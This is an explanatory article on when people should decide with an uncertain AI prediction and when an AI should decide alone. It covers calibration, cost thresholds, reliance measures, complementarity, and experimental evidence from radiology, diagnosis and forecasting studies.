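# When should people decide with an uncertain AI prediction, and when should the AI decide alone?

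## What an uncertain prediction is and three ways to act on it

Banks, courts and hospitals use AI systems to predict whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will commit another crime, or whether a patient has cancer. Many of these systems also estimate how likely each prediction is to be correct. An organisation can let the system decide alone, have a person look at the prediction and then decide, or leave some cases to the system and the rest to a person. Researchers in statistics, economics and psychology have studied which of these works best, using decision theory and experiments in which people do a task with and without an AI's help.

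A prediction is a statement about the world, and it does not settle what to do. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a model that puts a man's risk of dangerous prostate cancer at 40%. A doctor who doesn't know whether 40% counts as high or low cannot use the model to decide whether to take a biopsy (a tissue sample). The doctor also needs to know how bad each possible mistake would be.

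### Calibration

The number itself has to mean something first. A prediction is calibrated when the stated probability matches how often the event happens: of all the cases that a system puts at 70%, about 70% turn out true. Nobody can check this on a single case, since a 70% forecast of rain is not wrong just because the day stayed dry. It takes a long run of forecasts. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by the stated chance of rain. The five bands from 10% to 59% hold 99 of them:

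| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |

The share of rainy days falls inside the stated range in the lower three bands and somewhat above it in the upper two. But one more dry day in each of the upper bands would have brought those shares inside the range too, so there are too few days to tell whether the forecaster was slightly underconfident or just unlucky.

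A calibrated prediction can also be uninformative. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a better AI as one whose calibrated probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1.

Many machine-learning methods produce overconfident models, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Engineers can often correct this after training by comparing the model's scores with the true outcomes on cases held back from training, then fitting a curve that converts each raw score into a more accurate probability. Silva Filho and colleagues mostly discuss systems used in the same setting where engineers fitted the correction. A hospital with different patients may need a new correction.

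### The cost threshold

Suppose the possible action is a biopsy. There are two ways to go wrong: to act when there is no cancer, or to do nothing when there is. Write C(wrong action) and C(wrong inaction) for the harm of each, measured against the right choice in the same situation, and p for the calibrated probability of cancer. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(wrong action). Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C(wrong inaction). Acting is the better choice when the first product is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives the rule:

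**act when p > C(wrong action) / (C(wrong action) + C(wrong inaction))**

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) follows the same steps and credits the argument to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The threshold is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.8 when wrongly acting is four times as bad as wrongly not acting.

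The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer people's values from their behaviour. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. That is odds of 1 to 9, so, as Vickers and colleagues explain, the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more, which implies a ratio of four to one.

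So the threshold comes from the people who bear the consequences, not the model. A patient with young children may want any lethal cancer found early, while an older patient may dread the biopsy more. At the same 8% risk, one could reasonably have the biopsy and the other decline it. Before a system can act alone, someone has to decide how much weight to give each of these harms.

The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every risk estimate by ten. The ranking of patients stays the same, so a test of how well the model separates high risks from low ones would give the same result. But a man whose true risk is 40% would be told 4%, which is below the 10% threshold, and sent home. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states more generally that fixed cost thresholds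 no longer guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident or otherwise poorly calibrated. People can still search past data for a cut-off that works, but they have to search again whenever the costs change.

### One scan under three arrangements

Among 100 patients whose scans a calibrated system scores at 0.3, about 30 have cancer. A needless biopsy still counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 9. Doing a biopsy on all 100 patients would mean about 70 needless procedures, or 70 units of harm. Doing none would miss about 30 cancers, or 270 units. Under the rule, biopsy is therefore the better choice, even though each patient probably does not have cancer.

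Under **full automation**, the system acts on its prediction in every case, and no person decides. It compares 0.3 with 0.1 and orders the biopsy.

Under **augmentation**, a doctor sees the 0.3 and makes the final decision. The doctor may have private information, meaning knowledge about the case that isn't reflected in the prediction, such as a clean biopsy last month at another hospital. If that brings the chance of cancer below 0.1, waiting is better than the biopsy the automated rule would have ordered. But a doctor with no private information may read 0.3 as "probably fine" and send home a patient whom the rule would have biopsied.

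Under **selective automation**, the system decides the cases where its prediction is certain enough and passes the others to a person. How certain is enough depends on the costs of the possible mistakes. For a scan with a predicted probability of 0.3, the better action is a biopsy, with an expected cost of 0.7. At 0.02 the better action is to wait, with an expected cost of 0.18, and at 0.8 it is a biopsy, with an expected cost of 0.2. Suppose the hospital wants a doctor to look at a scan whenever the expected cost of the better action is above 0.5. Then the system clears every scan below about 0.06, orders a biopsy for every scan above 0.5, and passes the rest to a doctor, including the scan at 0.3. If both kinds of mistake had the same cost, the range passed to the doctor would be centered on 0.5, because the likelier answer is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

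Agarwal and colleagues treat all three ways to act as settings of one policy, which assigns each score to an automatic yes, an automatic no, or a person. The designer also chooses what that person sees: the exact probability, a rough signal such as "uncertain", or nothing. A system can also convey doubt with a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers that gets longer when the prediction is less certain. Or it can abstain, which means withholding its advice on some cases. Abstention is a form of augmentation because a person still decides every case.

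### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When a person has the last word, good advice can still go to waste and bad advice can still do harm. For yes-or-no decisions there are four possible outcomes, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use to connect people's behaviour with the quality of their decisions:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
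|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Right decision |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that they reject. The two rates are calculated on different pieces of advice, so both can be high for the same person.

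How often people agree with the AI doesn't show how well they decide, because that figure lumps the whole left-hand column together. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and the person follows it in 7. If those are the 7 right ones, all ten decisions are right. If the person follows all 3 wrong recommendations and only 4 of the right ones, just 4 decisions are right. Agreement is 70% both times. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculated in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that when the AI is right two-thirds of the time and the person follows it two-thirds of the time, the share of right decisions can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Agreement can mislead in real data too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that people who saw more of an AI's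 reasoning about used-car prices followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

People can also agree with an AI by coincidence. A doctor who would have ordered the biopsy anyway agrees with the system without relying on it, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred from such cases. Most researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then let them revise it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer, but this rate, like the rate of agreement, ignores whether people were right to follow the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead measures over-reliance and under-reliance, using only cases where the person's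 first answer differed from the AI's.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that count correct decisions in the same cases instead of errors. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, among those where they started wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer, among those where they started right and the AI was wrong. In a yes-or-no task, these equal 100% minus the under-reliance rate and 100% minus the over-reliance rate, respectively, provided both rates cover only initial disagreements.

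Asking people for a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Researchers also disagree about how to count cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person stays wrong. Those using the older approach count these cases as over-reliance, while those using the newer one leave them out, so two studies can report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

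Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more fundamentally to judging reliance by how each case turned out. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person has no private information and no way to spot its errors. That person's best option is to always follow the AI. They will get 90 of 100 decisions right, but their over-reliance rate will be 100% because they followed all ten wrong recommendations. The rate correctly describes what happened, but it isn't evidence that the person chose badly.

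Guo and colleagues propose looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and comparing how often the person sides with the AI to how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They attribute part of the lost performance to siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to siding with it in the wrong cases. These problems probably need different remedies. Someone who sides with the AI too rarely may only need to learn how accurate it is, while someone who sides with it in the wrong cases needs help telling good advice from bad. The simple rates remain useful for counting errors, but they don't show which of these problems a person has.

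### Beating the person, or beating both

Claims that people and AI "work well together" rest on one of two comparisons. The easier test is whether the person with the AI does better than the person alone. The harder one is whether they do better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone, which is complementarity. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call success on the easier test "human augmentation" and success on the harder one "human-AI synergy". (Their first term describes a gain in performance. Augmentation as an arrangement may or may not bring one.)

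In one experiment they cite, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help made people much more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, which is better than either alone.

The first pattern is the usual one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so the second comparison is impossible for more than nine in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 171 may not be typical of the rest.

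The right comparison depends on what the organisation is free to do. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the easier test applies, because the organisation cannot fully automate the decision. An organisation that can automate should use the harder test. It should also check how a paper defines complementarity. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the final decisions beat the AI alone, so a team scoring 75% on the birds would pass, even though the people did better without the AI.

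Most of these comparisons measure the accuracy of final decisions, including 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Accuracy is the right measure only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, ten missed cancers do as much harm as 90 needless biopsies, so a more accurate arrangement can still be worse for patients.

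## What a person must add for augmentation to beat automation

A doctor who always repeats the system's answer makes the same decisions as full automation, only more slowly. Augmentation can give better decisions only if the doctor adds something the automated rule lacks. That could be private information about the case or private stakes, meaning how much harm each mistake would do to this patient.

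### Private stakes

A calibrated system gives Anna and Ben each a 0.3 chance of cancer based on their scans. Anna considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, so her threshold for having a biopsy is 0.1. Ben had complications after an earlier biopsy and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so his threshold is 0.5. Anna should have the biopsy and Ben shouldn't, even though their chance of cancer is the same.

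If the hospital automates the decision with a single threshold of 0.25, the system orders a biopsy for both of them, which is wrong for Ben. If either mistake would do him 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.7 from the biopsy and 0.3 from waiting. Raising the threshold to 0.35 would spare Ben the biopsy but also deny Anna the one she needs. No single threshold suits them both, because they need different decisions at every score between 0.1 and 0.5.

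A more informative AI makes this conflict rarer, since more of its scores lie near 0 or 1 and fewer fall between the two thresholds. The hospital could also ask Ben how he compares the two mistakes. If he can say in advance, the system can apply his threshold and decide correctly without a doctor. So private stakes favour a human decision mainly when patients find it hard to put their preferences into numbers, or only work out what they want while talking through the options. Even then, the doctor has to find out what each patient wants, because applying one threshold to everybody would repeat the hospital's mistake.

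### Private information

The case for private information is clearest when both mistakes are equally bad, so only accuracy matters. If x is the calibrated probability of cancer, full automation is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 0.3, it predicts "no cancer" and is right 70% of the time.

An ideal reasoner, who sees x and combines it perfectly with some private information, is right at least max(x, 1 − x) of the time, as Agarwal and colleagues explain. This person can always ignore the private information and give the answer that x makes more likely, as automation would. They give the other answer only when the private information makes it the more likely one, which can only raise their expected accuracy. Automation therefore can't beat an ideal reasoner. Real people can fall below this bound, for example by giving a confident prediction too little weight.

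Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.3, so that 30 of them have cancer. A doctor examines them and finds a lump in 24 of the 30 with cancer and in 7 of the 70 without. Of the 31 patients with a lump, 24 (77%) have cancer. Of the 69 without one, 6 (9%) do. If the doctor answers "cancer" for patients with a lump and "no cancer" for the rest, 24 + 63 = 87 answers are right. Under automation, the AI answers "no cancer" for all 100 patients, and 70 answers are right.

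Some private information is too weak to change the doctor's decision. Suppose the doctor instead notices fatigue, which affects 15 of the 30 patients with cancer and 21 of the 70 without. Cancer is more common among the tired patients (15 of 36, or 42%) than among the others (15 of 64, or 23%). But "no cancer" is still the likelier answer for both groups, so the doctor gets 70 right, the same as the system. At a score of 0.45, the same rates of fatigue would raise a tired patient's chance of cancer to 58% and change the answer to "cancer". Weak private information can therefore help when the prediction is close to the threshold, but overturning a confident prediction takes much stronger evidence.

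The argument also works when one mistake is worse than the other. With the earlier losses of 9 units for a missed cancer and 1 for a needless biopsy, the automated rule orders a biopsy for everyone, for a total loss of 70 units. A doctor who skips the biopsy for patients without a lump does 7 needless biopsies and misses 6 cancers, for a total loss of 7 + 54 = 61 units. This improvement is much smaller than the jump from 70 to 87 right answers might suggest. None of these figures includes the doctor's time. An ideal reasoner with nothing useful to add only ties with automation, and the hospital still has to pay for the consultation.

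### Evidence that the person and the AI share

A person and an AI can be far more useful together than either is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them checks a patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that most flags are false alarms. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%. A hospital that treats only patients whose chance of disease is above 50% would never treat anyone based on the doctor or the AI alone, but it could treat patients flagged by both.

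The value of having both the doctor and the AI flag an X-ray depends on their making mistakes independently. If they read it in the same way, they raise the same false alarms, and the second flag adds almost nothing.

To study the cases in between, Amin and colleagues model evidence as a large pool of small, independent clues about some unknown quantity. The person has some of the clues and the AI has others. Their measure of overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose the person and the AI are equally good, and each of them alone would cut the expected squared error from 1 to 0.50. The model then gives these errors for the two combined:

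| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | Person alone or AI alone | Ideal combination | Combination that counts shared clues twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The last column shows results for someone who treats the AI's estimate as entirely separate evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. At 90% overlap, this person does worse with the AI than without it. An ideal reasoner would still gain 0.01 from the AI, but someone who misjudges the overlap can easily lose more than that.

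Amin and colleagues also consider an AI that improves by drawing more clues from the same pool. The overlap stays about the same, because the person is as likely to know the new clues as the old ones. If the person keeps counting shared clues twice, full automation eventually beats augmentation at any degree of overlap. The overlap can change when the AI gets access to a new kind of data. For instance, a clean biopsy at another hospital stops being private information once the two hospitals link their records.

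### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Unlike the ideal reasoner, a scientist who asks a new language model which experiments will succeed doesn't know exactly how much its predictions are worth. The scientist can collect hundreds of the model's forecasts in an afternoon and compare them with their own, but must run the experiments to find out which were right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) work out when such a person can be sure of gaining from using the AI's forecasts.

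In their basic model, the truth T is a number, such as the size of an effect. The person's signal H and the AI's signal A both follow the truth with some error:

**H = h × T + human error**

**A = a × T + AI error**

Here h and a are constants, and the errors follow a normal distribution. Byun and Wilder scale H so that it is the person's best guess without the AI. With the AI, the person can use H + b × A, where b is the weight given to A. The person knows everything about how H, A and T vary except how closely A follows T.

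The result depends on covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Write δ (delta) for the lowest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the person considers possible. Write γ (gamma) for the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. Some positive weight on the AI is certain to reduce the expected squared error if, and only if:

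**γ < δ × Var(H given T) / Var(H)**

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and the ratio is the share of the variation in the person's signal that is just noise. The largest reduction that this method can guarantee is:

**(δ × Var(H given T) / Var(H) − γ)² / Var(A)**

The AI helps only if its signal is informative about T − H, the part of the truth the person's guess missed. The δ term measures how much the signal is sure to reveal about that part. Shared errors make the AI less helpful, because an AI that is too high whenever the person is too high pushes the guess further from the truth. The guarantee holds when the δ term is larger than γ.

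Suppose δ = 0.4, the noise share is 0.5, γ = 0.1, and the truth and the AI's signal each have a variance of 1. The person's squared error without the AI is 0.50. The δ term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Subtracting γ leaves 0.1, and squaring that gives a guaranteed gain of 0.01. The error falls from 0.50 to 0.49 when the person gives the AI's signal a weight of 0.1. If γ were 0, the error would fall to 0.46. At γ = 0.2 the two terms cancel and no gain is guaranteed, although the person might still gain if the AI is better than the worst case.

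A guarantee is harder to get for better experts. If only a fifth of the variation in the person's signal were noise, the δ term would be 0.08, below a γ of 0.1. So when errors overlap, the people who can safely use an untested AI are mostly those whose own judgement is poor. Byun and Wilder see this as closer to automation than to complementarity. They also test only whether the person with the AI does better than the person alone, which is the easier of the two tests. Someone who knew how A relates to T could gain from any information in A that H lacks.

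The same condition applies in their model of yes-or-no decisions, where a person funds a project if its chance of success exceeds its cost. Under the rule they propose, the person's own choice stands unless the AI's signal would justify changing it at every level of AI accuracy the person considers possible.

Byun and Wilder then measured whether people and language models really do make the same errors. They compared forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with human forecasts on two sets of questions. ForecastBench covers future events and has 7,383 human forecasts. The other set asks for the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. The errors were positively correlated on both. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's. These are the correlations for the prompts they used on both sets, where 1 means that the errors move in lockstep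 and 0 means no linear relationship:

| Prompt | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Predict and correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Diverge from the model's own first reasoning | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Contrarian reasoning | 0.498 | −0.338 |

Only the contrarian prompt made much difference, and it turned the correlation negative only on the survey experiments. There, the combined forecast had 6.5% less error than the best forecast from the human signal alone, compared with 2.7% less under the ordinary prompt. The contrarian prompt raised the squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but those forecasts were more useful to people because their errors were different.

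The ForecastBench correlation probably overstates how much human and model reasoning overlap, because when something very unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human forecasts were also badly calibrated. Correcting their calibration cut their squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts then brought it to 0.153 at best. The survey experiments, which show much less overlap, are likely a better guide.

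### Why no fixed rule is safe

An organisation could combine the person's probability and the AI's with a formula, such as an average, instead of leaving the combination to a person. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, even when both probabilities are calibrated, any fixed rule for turning them into a yes or a no will be less accurate than both the person and the AI in some situation. The exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same party.

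Their proof contains a recipe for building such situations. This one has 34 patients, of whom 28 have cancer:

| Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Patients | Truth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | No cancer | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 | No cancer | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 12 | Cancer | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 12 | Cancer | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 2 | Cancer | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 2 | Cancer | 0.7 |

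The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 14 patients a cancer probability of 1.0, and all of them have cancer. Of the 15 patients the doctor puts at 0.8, 12 have cancer, and of the five at 0.4, two do. The same is true of the AI. Diagnosing cancer whenever the probability is above 0.5, each alone gets 29 of the 34 patients right. The average of the two probabilities is above 0.5 for every patient, so averaging misdiagnoses all six healthy patients and gets 28 right. Following whichever of the two is more confident also gets 28 right.

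A probability of 0.8 is correct across all the patients who receive it, but not among those to whom the other party gives 0.4, none of whom has cancer in this example. Calibration describes each party separately, so it doesn't show how often patients have cancer when the two disagree.

A hospital with records of past cases could notice that patients with one score of 0.8 and one of 0.4 always turn out healthy, adopt a rule for that combination, and get all 34 right. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that have to work in every possible situation, and this one would fail at a hospital where the same disagreement usually meant cancer. Peng and colleagues name learning from past outcomes as one route to successful collaboration. The other is combining several judges who make their errors independently. If each is right more often than not, a majority vote beats any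 one of them.

Always following the same party has one safe exception. If a calibrated doctor puts the chance at exactly 0 or 1, the doctor is right whatever the AI's score is. An organisation can therefore let the AI decide and have a person override only obvious mistakes, or the reverse. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a party that is 95% sure may be right less often than that when the two disagree.

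The theorem is about yes-or-no accuracy, and results can differ under other measures. In the example above, averaging the doctor's and the AI's probabilities made the yes-or-no answers less accurate, but it reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.106 for either alone to 0.081. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, averaging never does worse than the worse of the two. They leave open what happens when there are more than two possible answers. The theorem shows that bad situations exist for every such rule, but not how common they are.

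### Pooling answers by rule

A simple rule has worked well in medical diagnosis, which usually has far more than two possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers of doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical training. The doctors, who never saw the models' answers, had supplied 40,762 diagnoses, often as ranked lists. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

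Zöller and colleagues converted all the answers to standard medical terms. Each diagnosis then earned 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the list's source. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the clot, heart failure and pneumonia. If both weights are 1, the clot wins by 1.5 points to 1.33 for pneumonia. If the doctor's weight is 1.5 and the model's is 1, pneumonia wins by 1.83 to 1.75. The researchers set the weights by comparing answers with the correct diagnoses in a fifth of the cases, then tested the method on the rest.

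Adding one doctor's answers improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. The combination also beat the doctor alone, so it achieved complementarity. Groups that mixed doctors and models did better still, and they beat groups of only doctors or only models.

The explanation is that doctors and models often made different errors. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Doctors missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models had listed it in 31% to 51% of those. When both were wrong, they tended to choose different wrong answers. The terminology that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ while correct ones match. A yes-or-no question has only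 one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong will always agree.

This study therefore doesn't contradict the theorem or the correlations that Byun and Wilder found. The doctors and models answered separately, their errors differed, there were many possible answers, and the researchers had past cases from which to learn the weights. The study also didn't test augmentation, because a formula produced the final diagnosis. The results show the doctors had something to add, but a doctor who saw the models' lists might not have combined the answers as well as the formula did.

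How much doctors would add today is less clear. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Even within the study, adding a doctor helped the best model least. The cases were also written descriptions that editors selected partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues think the gains in real clinics would probably be smaller.

To beat automation, a person has to correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce. Making different errors from the AI helps only if the person can tell whose answer to trust. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of specially trained language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The AI alone scored 56. Someone who always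 knew which of the two to follow would score 69, but someone who always followed the experts would score 37, because they would gain 13 right answers and lose 32.

Errors on yes-or-no questions seem to overlap more. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as recognising skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They simulated a rule in which a person and an AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In these disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, so the cases that misled the AI often misled people too. In all ten datasets, the rule was still more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. This was largely because the AI was right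 in 77% of cases and people who saw its advice often rejected it when it was right.

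## How people weigh AI advice against their own judgement

People who see an AI's prediction often end up less accurate than the prediction itself, although an ideal reasoner wouldn't do worse, on average, for having seen it. Vaccaro and colleagues measured this shortfall in a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help.

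### The average result

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. It includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation on a task is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

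People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). That loss is small by the usual conventions, but on the average task it would have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46). Where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), although people still did much better with its help than on their own. As models improve, more tasks will move into the second group.

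Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments on hotel reviews and birds fit this idea. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both, but people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone only on the birds, where people alone were already better than the AI. Part of this difference may have arisen more simply, because people who favour their own answers lose less accuracy by doing so when those answers are good. But favouring their own answers could not by itself have produced a score above both, so on the birds people must also have followed the AI in the right cases.

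Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its prediction made a significant difference. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes mostly from comparing different groups of experiments, which may differ in other ways. The results also varied far more than they would by chance, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital or bank. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, so the meta-analysis mostly tests augmentation.

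All these experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's language models. The same three researchers later pooled studies on generative AI and found the same pattern. Individual experiments since then have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial run in late 2023, found that doctors' diagnoses were no more accurate with access to a language model than with conventional resources. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation, which marked the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, raised it to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. This is a more direct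 test of explanations than the comparison across experiments, because the same doctors worked with and without them, and its result agrees with that comparison.

### Combining two opinions

Suppose an AI puts the chance of disease at 0.9, and a doctor who hasn't seen that prediction puts it at 0.2. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, and disease and health were equally likely before anyone looked, multiplying the odds is a better way to combine them than averaging the probabilities. The AI's odds are 9 to 1, or 9, and the doctor's are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Their product is 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69. Averaging would give 0.55.

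It is easier to study how people depart from this rule after taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability, written logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is zero at 0.5, positive above and negative below. A person's final opinion p can then be described with two weights:

**logit p = b × logit(AI) + c × logit(own)**

An ideal reasoner has b = c = 1. Someone with b below 1 responds too little to the AI, and someone with c above 1 treats their own evidence as stronger than it is. Economists have used models like this since the 1980s to describe how people handle new information.

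The formula needs a correction when the event is rare or common. If a disease affects 20% of patients, an AI with no information beyond that rate will predict 0.2, and so will a doctor with none. Multiplying their odds gives 1 to 16, or a probability of about 0.06, because this counts the rarity of the disease twice. Subtracting the log-odds of the base rate from the AI's term fixes this, because the term then reflects only the information the AI adds to the base rate.

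### The radiologist experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and estimated these weights for 68 of them. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. An AI called CheXpert, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each of several conditions. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used.

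Most of these conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main analysis covers two broad findings: an abnormality around the heart and middle of the chest, and cloudy areas in the lungs.

Estimating the weights requires the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists read 60 patients four times: with neither the AI nor the patient's history, with each alone, and with both. The readings were at least two weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget the cases. Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The other 159 saw each patient only once, which let the researchers check that the average effects did not come from memory or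 repetition.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, the average gap between their opinion and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the panel's answers, so they had useful information the AI lacked. If a statistical formula had combined their unaided opinions with the AI's, instead of the radiologists doing so themselves, the result would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

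The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's help improved accuracy when it gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced accuracy when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who were unsure but harmed the accuracy of those who were confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal reasoner would not lose accuracy on average in any of these cases.

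Dislike of the AI doesn't seem to explain the result. Only 16% of the radiologists thought it was inaccurate, and about 60% had worked with AI tools before. Carelessness also seems an unlikely explanation, since paying a random subset for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Distrust and overconfidence

Agarwal and colleagues estimated b = 0.26 and c = 0.88 for the radiologists. The radiologists gave their own opinion almost full weight and gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it should have had. The researchers call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same neglect in the radiologists' data and in a newer experiment.

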